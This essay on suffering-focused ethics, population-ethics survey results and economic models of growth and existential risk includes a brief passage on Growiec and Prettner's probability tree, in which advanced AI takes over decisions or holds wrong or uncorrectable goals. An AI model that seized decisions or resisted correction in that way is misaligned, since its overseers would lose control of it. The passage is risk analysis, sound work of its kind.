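S-risks are speculative, but the history of farming can test whether growing power reduces suffering. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, people slaughtered about 6.6 billion chickens in 1961 and about 75 billion in 2022. The human population grew from about 3.1 billion to 8 billion in that time, so the number of chickens slaughtered per person rose from about two to more than nine. The number of pigs slaughtered each year roughly quadrupled, to about 1.5 billion. Official statistics record fish by weight, but the Danish philosopher Magnus Vinding estimates in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2023) that people harm more than a trillion a year.

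The number of chickens killed has grown elevenfold, but their total suffering has not necessarily grown, partly because they die younger. American birds took about 63 days to reach market weight in 1960 and now take about 47. If that change is typical, the total time chickens spend in sheds has grown about eightfold. Their total suffering would then have stayed the same only if an average day in a chicken's life had become nearly 90% less bad.

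Martin Zuidhof and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported in 2014 that chickens of a 1957 strain weighed about 0.9 kilograms at eight weeks, while those of a 2005 strain on the same feed weighed about 4.2 kilograms. Growing this fast makes birds more prone to lameness and heart failure. Some conditions have improved. The European Union banned barren battery cages from 2012, and more than a third of American laying hens now live outside cages.

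It is less clear whether the chickens' lives are bad overall, and the two experts whose scores Knutsson cites disagreed sharply about chickens raised for meat. Counting wild animals makes the total even harder to judge. Farming has replaced much forest and grassland, and if wild lives are as bad as Tomasik thinks, this may have prevented a lot of suffering.

But the figures undermine the idea that suffering falls automatically as people become richer and more capable. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (Anthis, 2022) observes that factory farming can support either side of the argument. Hardly anyone wants chickens to suffer, so people with more control over the world might stop causing this unintended harm, and Anthis thinks technology may end it. On the other hand, people can already end it and choose not to.

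### How much suffering should count

Anyone who wants to pass on a concern for suffering has to decide how strong it should be. They could treat suffering as one value among several and give a unit of it the same weight as a unit of happiness. They could give it extra weight, so that preventing a unit of suffering matters more than creating a unit of happiness. Or they could give it strict priority, so that no amount of happiness makes up for any suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) uses the term "suffering-focused ethics" to cover both extra weight and strict priority.

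In a hypothetical world of 100 billion people, 99 billion have lives worth +1 each and 1 billion have lives worth −20 each.

| View | Value compared with an empty world |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 99 − 20 = +79 billion |
| Suffering counts five times | 99 − 100 = −1 billion |
| Strict priority | Bad, whatever the number of happy people |

The society's weighted value becomes negative when suffering counts more than 4.95 times as much as happiness. Suppose the society grows tenfold and keeps the same proportions, as value-neutral expansion might allow. With equal weights, its value rises from 79 billion to 790 billion. If suffering counts five times as much as happiness, the society's value falls from −1 billion to −10 billion. People who agree on all the facts about this society can therefore disagree about whether it should grow.

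They may also be disagreeing about how to measure suffering. Anthis thinks there is no natural unit of happiness or suffering, so he treats one unit of each as equal. Someone who scores the miserable lives at −100 and uses equal weights reaches the same answer as someone who scores them at −20 and multiplies by five. A claim about weights means little until people agree on how to measure happiness and suffering, for example by asking how much pleasure someone would want in exchange for an hour of pain.

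The weight of suffering relative to happiness may also change as a population grows. Thomas Hurka has argued that each additional happy life may add less value than the one before. Derek Parfit wrote that "the badness of extra suffering never declines", though he eventually rejected the idea that the value of extra happiness declines. If Hurka is right about happiness and Parfit about suffering, the same mix of lives could make a small society good and an enormous one bad.

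As a classical utilitarian, Vinding once reasoned that death is bad because it means less happy life, so failing to create a happy person must be bad for the same reason. He now thinks death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated wishes it involves, and someone who never exists has neither. This view is consistent, but it makes it hard to object to the painless death of a contented calf that has no plans for its future.

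Vinding also asks what it means for one person's happiness to outweigh another's suffering. In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, a city's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a basement, and some citizens leave when they learn of it. Vinding considers the real world much worse than Omelas, citing about 200 million people who put their own lives in the lowest category in a survey for the World Happiness Report.

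This is a reasonable challenge to equal weights, but people who give suffering strict priority also face a version of it. If they would let one person suffer to spare a million others, they have to explain in what sense the million people's pain outweighs the one person's, since nobody feels the total.

Some people accept strict priority because they think happiness is simply the absence of suffering. Sotala and Gloor trace this view to Epicurus and Buddhism. On this view, pleasure is good because it relieves cravings and distracts people from discomfort, so creating a new happy person has no value in itself. This explains why a cold drink is pleasant on a hot day. It is harder to explain why a beautiful song, heard unexpectedly, seems to improve the afternoon of someone who was already perfectly content.

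### Objections to strict priority

If any suffering takes priority over all happiness, then a paradise of billions in which one person stubs a toe is worse than an empty world. Most defenders of this priority avoid that conclusion by limiting it to extreme suffering, such as torture, so that ordinary happiness can compensate for a stubbed toe.

This threshold creates another difficulty. Suppose an hour of slightly milder pain for each of a thousand people is worse than an hour of torture for one person, a slightly milder pain still for a million people is worse again, and so on. After enough steps, an immense crowd has mild headaches. If each step makes things worse, the headaches are worse than the torture. Anyone who denies this must reject one of the steps and say that one person's pain at some level is worse than a barely milder pain for any number of people.

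Her best reply is that the step marks a real change, perhaps the point at which pain becomes unbearable and the victim would give up anything to make it stop. Vinding discusses various places where a threshold might lie between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering. A blurred boundary makes the difficulty less obvious but doesn't remove it, because two nearly identical pains still differ greatly in moral importance.

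Risk is a more practical problem. Driving to a concert involves a small chance that somebody will burn to death in a crash. If nothing can compensate for extreme suffering, and even the smallest chance of it counts, enjoying the concert can never justify the drive. A defender can reply that staying at home is also dangerous, and that people who never enjoy themselves are less able to help others. But these replies only affect which choice has the lower risk. The view still requires choosing the smaller chance of extreme suffering, even if the difference is slight and the other choice would bring far more happiness.

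People also accept pain in their own lives for the sake of other goods, as runners and climbers do. A defender of strict priority can answer that choosing pain for oneself doesn't give anyone permission to impose it on others. That is true, but it doesn't show that a runner is wrong to think her own race was worth the pain. Strict priority without any other moral limits also faces R. N. Smart's objection that it would require a ruler who could painlessly end the world to do so.

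Giving suffering extra weight avoids most of these problems, but it means that enough mild happiness can always compensate for terrible lives. If suffering counts five times as much as happiness, a world with 1 billion lives at −20 becomes good once it also has more than 100 billion lives at +1. Someone who would walk away from Omelas may find that as hard to accept as anything the strict view implies.

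### Whether humanity's expansion would be good

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz defended humanity's expansion in a 2018 essay, *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*. Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. They argued that future people will be better able to get what they want, that most people care at least somewhat about others, and that few want suffering for its own sake. They also thought that work to prevent extinction tends to encourage peace and cooperation, which would improve the future if humanity survives.

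Their argument about what people want is strongest where people notice suffering and can easily relieve it, and weaker for beings outside most people's concern, such as the chickens. In 2021, Anthony DiGiovanni replied to their essay in *A longtermist critique*, arguing that someone who cares about the long-term future need not accept its positive conclusion, especially if she gives suffering extra weight.

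Anthis thinks both the essay and later work like it overlook many arguments. In his view, small and strange digital minds may be numerous, and they may be unable to protect themselves or offer anything in a bargain. Powerful agents might threaten to create suffering to extract concessions from rivals. More wealth may not make people happier. He notes that reported happiness in the United States had changed little since 1972, apart from a dip during the Covid-19 pandemic.

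He scored the arguments on both sides and combined the scores in several ways. The result was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. These percentages describe his own scores under different methods, and he asks readers to take them with "golf balls of salt". His list is useful mainly because it makes reaching a verdict from one or two favourite arguments harder.

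A small positive expected value might not justify making survival the priority. Suppose, with invented numbers, that if humanity survives, there is a 90% chance of a future worth +100 and a 10% chance of one worth −500. Survival then has an expected value of 90 − 50 = +40, so raising its chance by one percentage point would add 0.4. If survival is already nearly certain, moving one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one would add 6, fifteen times as much. If the losses count double, survival has an expected value of 90 − 100 = −10.

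Anthis therefore favours work on what he calls quality risks, which concern how well future individuals live, over work on population risks, which concern how many there are. His conclusion depends on how much each kind of work can achieve. If the same resources could add either fifteen percentage points of survival or one of improvement, the two kinds of work would be equally worthwhile in this example.

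A supporter of expansion can answer that survival keeps the choice open, because later people could stop expanding if they learned it was bad, but an extinct species could not reverse its extinction. Tomasik and Anthis both reply that this assumes later people will choose well, which the critics doubt. Anthis adds that a civilisation spread across many stars might have no way to stop. The supporter's argument is still somewhat persuasive for people who trust their successors' judgement more than their own present judgement, but she needs evidence that this trust is deserved.

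If humans went extinct, aliens might also settle space in their place. Tomasik considers a case in which settlement by humans with humane values has a value of −0.5 and settlement by aliens has a value of −1. If humans were sure to keep their values, they should settle space only if the chance of aliens arriving later were above 50%. If there is an even chance that humans lose control and do as badly as the aliens, human settlement has an expected value of −0.75, so the chance of aliens would have to exceed 75%. Tomasik thinks it is hard to be that confident, but he remains uncertain whether human settlement would be better or worse.

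Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, examined the moral part of the question in *The Weight of Suffering* (2022). He derived a striking conclusion from principles that many people find plausible, namely that there is some depth of suffering that no amount of well-being can compensate for. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some group of terrible lives is so bad that no number of lives just barely not worth living would be worse.
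2. Adding any group of happy lives makes the world worse if enough lives not worth living come with it.
3. Suppose a group of happy lives could fully compensate for the terrible ones. By the second premise, the same happy lives could not compensate for a large enough number of barely bad ones.
4. The barely bad lives would then be worse than the terrible lives, which contradicts the first premise.

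The last step assumes that if one group is worse than another when each exists alongside the same happy people, it is also worse when each exists alone. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject this assumption or one of the premises. They might accept that enough people with slightly disappointing lives are worse than a great many people in torment, or that enough bliss makes any number of mildly bad lives worth adding. If Mogensen's conclusion is right, and the future is likely to contain suffering that deep, then more happy people cannot make expansion good. If the conclusion is wrong, whether expansion is good depends on numbers that nobody knows.

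Tomasik thinks that people who fear future suffering would almost certainly fail if they tried to stop everyone else from developing the technology, and that those who kept developing it would end up with most of the power. He suggests that they instead offer to let others settle space in exchange for stronger safeguards, such as agreements not to spread wildlife or run simulations that contain suffering. Both sides can gain from compromise. Two groups that pay for opposing campaigns, for example, could cancel both and spend the money on something they both want. Compromise gives people with a minority value a realistic way to preserve part of it, provided they have something the majority needs.

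### What people say they want

Such a bargain might be easier than it sounds, because many people outside philosophy say they care about future suffering. Max Tegmark is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technology. In *Superintelligence survey* (2017), he asked visitors to the institute's website, "What should a future civilization strive for?" The institute published answers from the first 14,866 people. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports that minimising suffering was the most popular aim, ranked highest by roughly a third of them.

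Anyone could take the survey, which accompanied Tegmark's book about AI. People who read such books or visit the institute's website are probably not typical, however many of them responded. The question also didn't measure how much weight people gave to suffering. Someone could have chosen it because it seemed the most urgent problem, without thinking it took priority over all happiness.

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, tried to measure more directly how much weight people give suffering relative to happiness, in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 474 Americans considered a world in which happy people felt as if they were falling in love and unhappy people felt as if they were being tortured. Those who judged the population as a whole said about 76% of people would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world. Others,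 who imagined everyone alternating between the two feelings, said people would have to be happy about 75% of the time.

This implies that suffering counts about three times as much as happiness, but participants may have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love. In a later experiment with 278 people, Caviola and colleagues described mild happiness and mild suffering of equal intensity, and specified that someone who had an hour of each would consider the combination neutral. The average requirement fell to about 62% happy people, or 60% happy time, which makes suffering count roughly one and a half times as much. The most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants said 50% or 51%.

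If suffering gets three times the weight, the imaginary world of 100 billion people is worth 99 − 60 = +39 billion, and at one and a half times it is worth +69 billion. On these averages, most of its supposed badness disappears. But people seem to be much more demanding when they imagine creating a world themselves. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites a pilot study by Caviola and colleagues in which 172 people said how many happy people per unhappy person a new world would need before they would press a button to create it. The average answer was about 100 to 1, close to the imaginary world's ratio of 99 to 1.

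People's answers also changed when they judged one new life at a time. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people to imagine a world of a million people with neutral lives, and to rate the effect of adding one person from 1 (worse) to 7 (better), with 4 meaning no change. Adding an extremely happy person scored 5.06 on average, and adding an extremely unhappy one scored 3.08. Both averages are about the same distance from 4, so participants gave suffering no detectable extra weight. They also disagreed with philosophers who think creating a happy person is morally neutral.

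The Center for Reducing Suffering summarises another experiment, in which participants generally preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but preferred 1 billion happy people to 10 billion. Their preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger as the populations became larger. The Center infers that democratic governments that want to represent their citizens should care more about preventing vast miserable populations than about creating vast happy ones.

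This goes a little beyond the evidence. None of the populations was larger than 10 billion, and some participants may have worried about overcrowding even though the instructions ruled it out. The median ideal size for a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people, less than a thousandth of the number alive today. Few people would see that as a reason to want today's population to be that small.

Participants' answers to questions about intensity are another reason to doubt that they weighed happiness and suffering consistently. Caviola and colleagues asked some of them about a scale on which mild happiness was +1 and extreme suffering was −100. With equal weights, more than 99% of people would have to be happy to make up for the suffering of the others, but the average answer was 82%. Other participants considered extreme happiness at +100 and mild suffering at −1. Equal weights would require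 only about 1% to be happy, but the average answer was 62%. Taken literally, a point of suffering counted about a twentieth as much as a point of happiness in the first case and about 160 times as much in the second. Most participants probably wanted a comfortable majority of happy people and adjusted its size a little for intensity.

Reinstein's *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022* contains further criticisms from two reviewers. Stijn Bruers suggests that people may have appeared to give suffering more weight only because of the wording. If they also wanted 60% of a population to be unhappy before calling it bad overall, they would be treating happiness and suffering alike and making no judgement about populations in between. An anonymous reviewer objects that an average of very different moral views may match nobody's view, and that the experiments forced people to do a kind of arithmetic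 they might reject. In one experiment, fewer than half the participants recognised that two populations had the same total happiness.

Both reviewers still found the research valuable, and Reinstein recommends repeating it in other countries with different wording. He looked for follow-up studies and found none. A much smaller 2015 survey by Tomasik, which the Center for Reducing Suffering also cites, suggests that averages can hide disagreement between respondents. Tomasik asked 99 people whether they would accept a minute of extreme suffering for extra years of happy life. About 45% said no number of years would be enough, which resembles strict priority, while the others would accept the trade for some number of years.

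People can also change their minds when they think longer. Some participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiments preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers were slightly less miserable and so raised average happiness. Participants gave more weight to total happiness when prompted to reflect. In the discussion of *The Psychology of Population Ethics*, one of the experimenters warns against basing policy on such first reactions, because most people have never considered these questions and their answers depend on how the questions are put.

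## Whether faster progress makes the future better, 2013–2026

Someone who knew exactly how much weight to give suffering would still have to predict how faster progress would change the future. The usual argument for faster progress starts from past gains in health and income. Around 1800, more than four children in ten died before the age of five, and by 2022 fewer than one in twenty-five did. World life expectancy rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 today. Average income per person, adjusted for prices, has grown roughly fourteenfold since 1820. When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease still killed about two million people a year, so reaching that stage a year earlier would have saved a great many lives.

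The history of health supports faster progress in medicine more clearly than faster growth in everything at once. The demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising national incomes accounted for only 10 to 25% of the gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. Most of the rest probably came from vaccines, insecticides and knowledge of hygiene, which poor countries could use too.

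### Speeding up and changing direction

In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead distinguished speeding up development from changing its trajectory. Speeding up development makes the later stages of history arrive sooner, while changing its trajectory alters what those stages are like. Karnofsky's distinction between rowing and steering is much the same.

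Suppose life is worth 1 unit a year now, and after a long climb it will be worth 100 units a year for a million years. If everything happens one year sooner and the end date stays the same, people lose a year worth 1 unit and gain a year worth 100, for a net benefit of 99. Making the million-year plateau 1% better would instead add about a million units. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* had made a similar comparison in 2003, estimating that, for a utilitarian, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Beckstead added that lasting changes much smaller than extinction could also matter enormously.

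The comparison depends on the improvement lasting. If the 1% improvement faded after a century, it would be worth about 100 units, hardly more than speeding up progress by a year. Very few people have done something that will predictably make life better in 10,000 years, but a researcher who brings a vaccine forward by a year can often count the lives saved. Beckstead's argument is strongest for extinction, because extinction is clearly permanent.

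### When the end also comes sooner

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord questions whether faster progress makes the future better. He imagines a burst of progress that puts science, the economy, institutions and moral norms permanently one year ahead of where they would have been. Whether this is good depends on what eventually brings humanity to an end.

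Let q(t) be the quality of life in year t, and let T be humanity's last year without the burst. The total without the burst is q(1) + q(2) + … + q(T). If the end date is fixed, the burst removes q(1) and adds q(T+1), a gain of q(T+1) − q(1). But if humanity's end depends on how far progress has gone, it also comes a year sooner, so the burst removes q(1) and adds nothing. In a ten-year history in which quality of life rises from 1 to 10, the totals are as follows.

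| | Quality of life, year by year | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No burst | 1 to 10 | 55 |
| A year ahead, same end date | 2 to 11 | 65 |
| A year ahead, end a year sooner | 2 to 10 | 54 |

Ord compares progress that also brings humanity's end closer to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer. Faster progress would not change when the sun burns out or an asteroid hits, but it would probably bring forward an end caused by nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow build-up of bureaucracy. Ord doesn't say which kind of ending is more likely, and he insists that he is not arguing against progress. He objects that historians have carefully shown how much progress has improved life without asking whether it also shortens the future.

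In the example, faster progress still looks like a good bet. If p is the chance that the end date moves with progress, the expected change is 10(1 − p) − p, or 10 − 11p, which is positive unless p is at least 10/11, about 91%. In general, advancing progress is a bad bet if p exceeds 1 − q(1)/q(T+1). If the last year would be only twice as good as the present one, this threshold falls to 50%. If civilisation declines until its last year is worse than this one, advancing progress reduces total value even when the end date is fixed.

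Anyone who counts the welfare of farmed chickens may think q(1), the value of the present year, is already negative. She should then be pleased to skip this year, even if the end comes sooner. But Ord stipulates that moral norms advance along with technology, and value-neutral expansion doesn't guarantee this. Southland would not skip the year if it got next year's chicken sheds but kept this year's morals.

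*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* replies to Ord that futures with a fixed end probably contain much more value, because a civilisation that destroys itself probably does so early, while it is still confined to one planet and badly governed. On this view, people deciding now should give more weight to the futures in which they survive, where speed helps. The reply is partly right, but it compares the wrong quantities. When the end is fixed, advancing progress by a year gains the value of the last year minus that of the first, however long the future is. So a very long future favours speed only if its last year is very good. If an end that moves with progress is fifteen times as likely as a fixed one, the last year must be more than sixteen times as good as the present for speed to be better on balance.

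Economists can also reply by discounting, which means giving less weight to later years. At 3% a year, the losing case in the example becomes a small gain of about 0.36, because the nine earlier improvements outweigh the missing final year. Some discounting is reasonable, since something else might kill everyone before year ten. Giving people less weight merely because they live later is much harder to defend. At 3%, one death today would matter more than two million deaths 500 years from now. Ord thinks this turns the case for progress into robbing future people to benefit present ones. He suspects that many economists missed the problem because they model progress as continuing forever, so moving the curve forward always brings in another year, which reminds him of a Ponzi scheme.

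Technology also protects people from natural disasters, which counts in favor of progress, but the benefit is small. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall concluded in 2019, based on how long humans have already survived, that the chance of natural extinction in any year is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. The risks people have created appear to be much larger.

All these calculations assume that speed affects when the end comes but not the odds of survival. In the million-year plateau example, a year's advance was worth 99 units and the whole future about 100 million. If going faster raised the chance of extinction by even one in a million, the benefit would be canceled. If it made extinction slightly less likely, the benefit would be far larger than in Ord's model.

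### Growth and the odds of survival

Economists have built models in which speed can change those odds. In the first version of the best-known model, *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) found that danger may rise and then fall as societies get richer. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) separate the danger of having a technology (state risk) from the danger of developing it (transition risk).

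Let δ be the hazard rate, roughly the chance of an existential catastrophe in a given year if none has happened yet. Adding δ up over all time gives the cumulative risk X, and the chance of surviving forever is e^−X. With pure state risk, δ depends only on the level of technology A:

X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (speed of progress at A) dA

Doubling the speed of progress at every level of technology halves X, the yearly hazard added up over time, because the world spends half as long at each dangerous level. Suppose the hazard is 1% a year through a dangerous period that would last 100 years, and zero afterwards. X is 1, and the chance of survival is 37%. If people get through the period in 50 years, the chance rises to 61%. If they stop progress halfway and stay there, they face 1% every year forever and eventually die out.

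This explains how faster progress can make the next decade riskier but the whole future safer. It depends on the hazard eventually falling fast enough. If it never does, X is infinite, and in the pure state-risk model a temporary acceleration does not change the probability of eventual extinction.

Transition risk, by contrast, comes from the process of developing technology. A laboratory that alters viruses is dangerous while it experiments, and the danger may stop if the experiments do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this hazard at any moment as the speed of progress raised to a power ζ, multiplied by a factor that depends on the technology and on policy. If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, because people run the same experiments in less time. If ζ is above 1, going faster adds risk, because running experiments close together is more dangerous than spreading them out.

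This example combines the two risks using invented numbers. Suppose the world has dangerous progress ahead that would take 100 years at today's speed. State risk is 0.4% a year, and transition risk is 0.1% a year times the square of the speed, where today's speed is 1.

| Speed | Years taken | Cumulative risk X | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 0.85 | 57% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.50 | 39% |
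| 2 | 50 | 0.40 | 33% |
| 4 | 25 | 0.50 | 39% |

The safest speed here is twice today's. If state risk were only 0.025% a year, the safest speed would be half of today's. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the paper's claim that the safest speed can be finite but stays above zero as long as standing still carries any risk. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that the safest speed "may easily be high". That is possible, but their equations can't show whether today's speed is above or below the safest one. Finding out would require measuring both kinds of risk, which nobody knows how to do.

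Both versions of the model also let societies spend money on safety. In the 2020 version, the hazard is proportional to C^ε × H^−β, where C is consumption and H is spending on safety. If ε is 1 and β is 0.5, a tenfold rise in consumption requires a hundredfold rise in safety spending to keep the hazard constant. A rich society might choose to spend this much, because more consumption adds little to life when people already have plenty, while the future they could lose has become more valuable. The hazard then rises and later falls, following an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality follows the same pattern as countries develop.

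Survival may require spending most of what people could consume on safety. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that in the later version humanity can survive only if the share of potential consumption that people consume falls towards zero fast enough. People could still get richer. If potential consumption grew a hundredfold and they consumed a tenth of it, they would consume ten times as much as before and spend the other 90% on safety. But it is hard to imagine voters agreeing to this during a century without a disaster.

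Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume for much of their argument that a sensible planner sets policy. They also give an example in which faster growth is fatal because safety improves only with time, as it might if treaties took twenty years to negotiate however fast laboratories worked. The hazard is A × (1 + t)^−2, where A is the level of technology, so the danger per unit of technology falls as the years pass. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

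Critics have mostly attacked the link between wealth and safety. The philosopher David Thorstad, according to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, objects that the 2020 model makes consumption the source of danger, when the worst risks probably come from technology. The later version partly answers this by tying the hazard directly to technology. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2020 paper, a reader objected that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the danger should fall almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing new weapons. Transition risk now covers that possibility, although existing weapons would still need guarding. It is harder to accommodate another commenter's point that countries build dangerous technology because they fear conquest, and may keep doing so however rich they become. The United States and the Soviet Union built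 most of their warheads while their citizens were richer than they had ever been.

These models also measure success only by survival, so a planner who brought Southland safely through its dangerous century would count as a complete success, whatever happened in the sheds.

### How much risk growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones asked in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) when a society should stop using a technology that makes people richer but might kill everyone. His example is artificial intelligence that raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk of extinction. Society runs it for T years and then stops. It chooses T to maximise the chance of survival times the well-being of the survivors:

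e^(−0.01T) × u(c), where c = e^(0.1T)

Suppose well-being is u = 6 + log c, where c is consumption relative to today's. A year of life today is then worth six times a year's consumption. The best choice is to continue until 6 + 0.1T equals 0.1 ÷ 0.01, or 10, so T is 40 years. Society has a 67% chance of surviving that long, and if it does, people end up 55 times as rich. With the same technology, but with extra consumption losing its value faster, so that u = 7 − 1/c, society should stop after about four and a half years. It would then be 57% richer, with a 96% chance of survival.

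Jones also considered a technology that cures diseases, and found that it made much larger risks acceptable. For example, someone with 40 years left who could have 80 instead might accept almost a 50% chance of immediate death, if she cared only about years of life. The trade is different for humanity, because extinction leaves no one to carry on and also prevents the lives of everyone who would have come later. Adding up only the interests of people now alive will therefore justify gambles that Beckstead would reject.

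Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner extend this work to AI that could do every economically valuable job better than people. They draw a tree with four branches: the AI arrives (p₁), takes over the important decisions (p₂), has the wrong goals (p₃), or starts with good goals that nobody can correct when circumstances change (p₄). The chance of doom is:

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every branch has a probability of one half, this comes to 19%. They offer such numbers only as illustrations. Their main question is how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for 30% annual growth instead of 1.75%, with a 3% discount rate. They measure well-being by:

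u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

θ sets how quickly extra consumption C loses its value, and at θ = 1 the formula becomes log C. The planner accepts up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction when θ = 1, but only up to 0.28% when θ = 1.5, a value Growiec and Prettner consider realistic. When θ is above 1, no amount of wealth can raise well-being past a ceiling, so a planner already near the ceiling has little to gain from growth.

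How near she is also depends on how much people consume today relative to the minimum they need to survive. The formula sets that minimum at C = 1 and gives a life at that level no value. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. This seems far too high, because it would mean someone in a rich country could survive on about a dollar a year. Repeating the calculation with a ratio of 50 gives quite different answers.

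| | Today's consumption is 47,000 times the minimum | Today's consumption is 50 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | 45% | 68% |
| θ = 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |

So the tolerable risk is tiny largely because of how they scale consumption. Their conclusion about spending on safety depends less on this choice. With θ = 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction, and with the lower ratio she would still give up about 75%. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because at 30% growth, losing seven-eighths of consumption sets people back only seven years.

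Growiec and Prettner also consider a case in which danger rises with consumption and nobody spends anything on safety. In a simple version, humanity's expected lifespan is √(π ÷ 2εg), where g is the growth rate and ε is the strength of the link between growth and danger. If ε is 0.001, the expected lifespan is about 177 years at 5% growth and about 72 years at 30%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a much more hopeful result, mainly because the planner in their model recognizes the danger and spends to reduce it.

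### Knowledge that serves harm as well

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white or grey, meaning good or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asked what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with ordinary household materials. Physicists in the 1930s could not have known that this was impossible. Cities would probably not have lasted long, because any population of millions includes a few people who would use such a weapon.

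Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they leave the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent crimes, countries can't reliably solve global problems, and people have very varied motives. Leaving it would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom admitted that the surveillance needed for this might lead to tyranny, and Southland's government would have found such surveillance very useful.

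The urn shows why a good record is weak evidence of safety. If each major invention has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being black, people can make 1,000 of them with a 90% chance of drawing none. After 10,000 inventions the chance is down to 37%, and after 50,000 it is below 1%. Drawing faster doesn't change how many balls people draw on the way to a given level of technology, so speed matters only if it affects how ready they are. The numbers are made up, though, and the image leaves out that whether a ball is black can depend on what people have already drawn. For example, a virus that would end one civilisation might be only a nuisance to another that could make a vaccine in a week.

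The physicist Michael Nielsen prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes as technology and institutions change. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) begins with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert. More than a thousand people were seriously exposed to radioactive fallout. Nielsen is glad that physicists were not also wrong eight years earlier, when they calculated that such a bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere.

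Nielsen's main argument is that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use". Knowing how a virus evades the immune system can help someone design a gene therapy that the body won't reject, or make a disease worse. Researchers can't develop the therapy without that knowledge. Quantum mechanics similarly led to both computer chips and nuclear weapons. Nielsen therefore expects restrictions built into a tool to offer little protection. The makers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from its training data, but he thinks others could easily add that knowledge back, and that medical researchers would have good reasons to.

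This argument doesn't establish that knowledge does as much harm as good. Nielsen calls that an empirical question about the universe and sees no reason in advance to expect either answer. People's motives also matter. If far more people want to cure diseases than to spread them, value-free knowledge will mostly do good, until a weapon appears that lets one person do more harm than a million others can do good. The argument is also about deep understanding, so it applies less to particular tools such as seat belts, which are hard to use as weapons.

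Safety has sometimes improved as technology has become more powerful. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, observes that violence between individuals has fallen over four centuries, even as technology gave individuals more power to harm. Deaths per airline passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. He points out that people control fire mainly by making their surroundings safer, not by restricting what a match can do. The United States spends more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, through building codes, materials and alarms, so a lit match seldom burns down a city. Airlines, however, have a commercial reason to improve safety, because they lose customers when their planes crash. Companies have supplied much less safety where harm arrives slowly or falls on other people, as with asbestos and carbon dioxide. Nielsen wants safety and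 capability to accelerate together, which he calls "coceleration".

For anyone concerned about suffering, the problem of dual use extends beyond weapons. A complete understanding of pain would help doctors abolish it, but would also help torturers prolong it. Breeders could use their understanding of chicken genetics to produce birds that live comfortably, but so far they have mostly used it to produce birds that grow fast.

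### Choosing what to speed up

If speeding everything up is a gamble, people can try to speed up the protective parts. Bostrom named this differential technological development in 2002. He proposed that people delay dangerous technologies and bring forward those that reduce existential risk. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues later distinguished technologies that make a dangerous one safer, such as better reactor controls, from defences like vaccines and from substitutes, as when wind turbines replace coal. (Defensive acceleration, a programme of the 2020s, builds on the same idea.)

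The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than how soon they arrive. Suppose a dangerous technology carries a 1% annual risk of catastrophe until a defence arrives 20 years later. The total risk is about 18%. If both arrive ten years sooner, the gap is still 20 years and the risk is still about 18%. If only the defence arrives ten years sooner, the risk falls to about 10%. Ord accepts that advancing some technologies ahead of others could do a lot of good, but he points out that this is no longer an argument for progress in general. If progress as a whole turned out to be harmful but some parts were good, the remaining parts would have to be even worse than the average.

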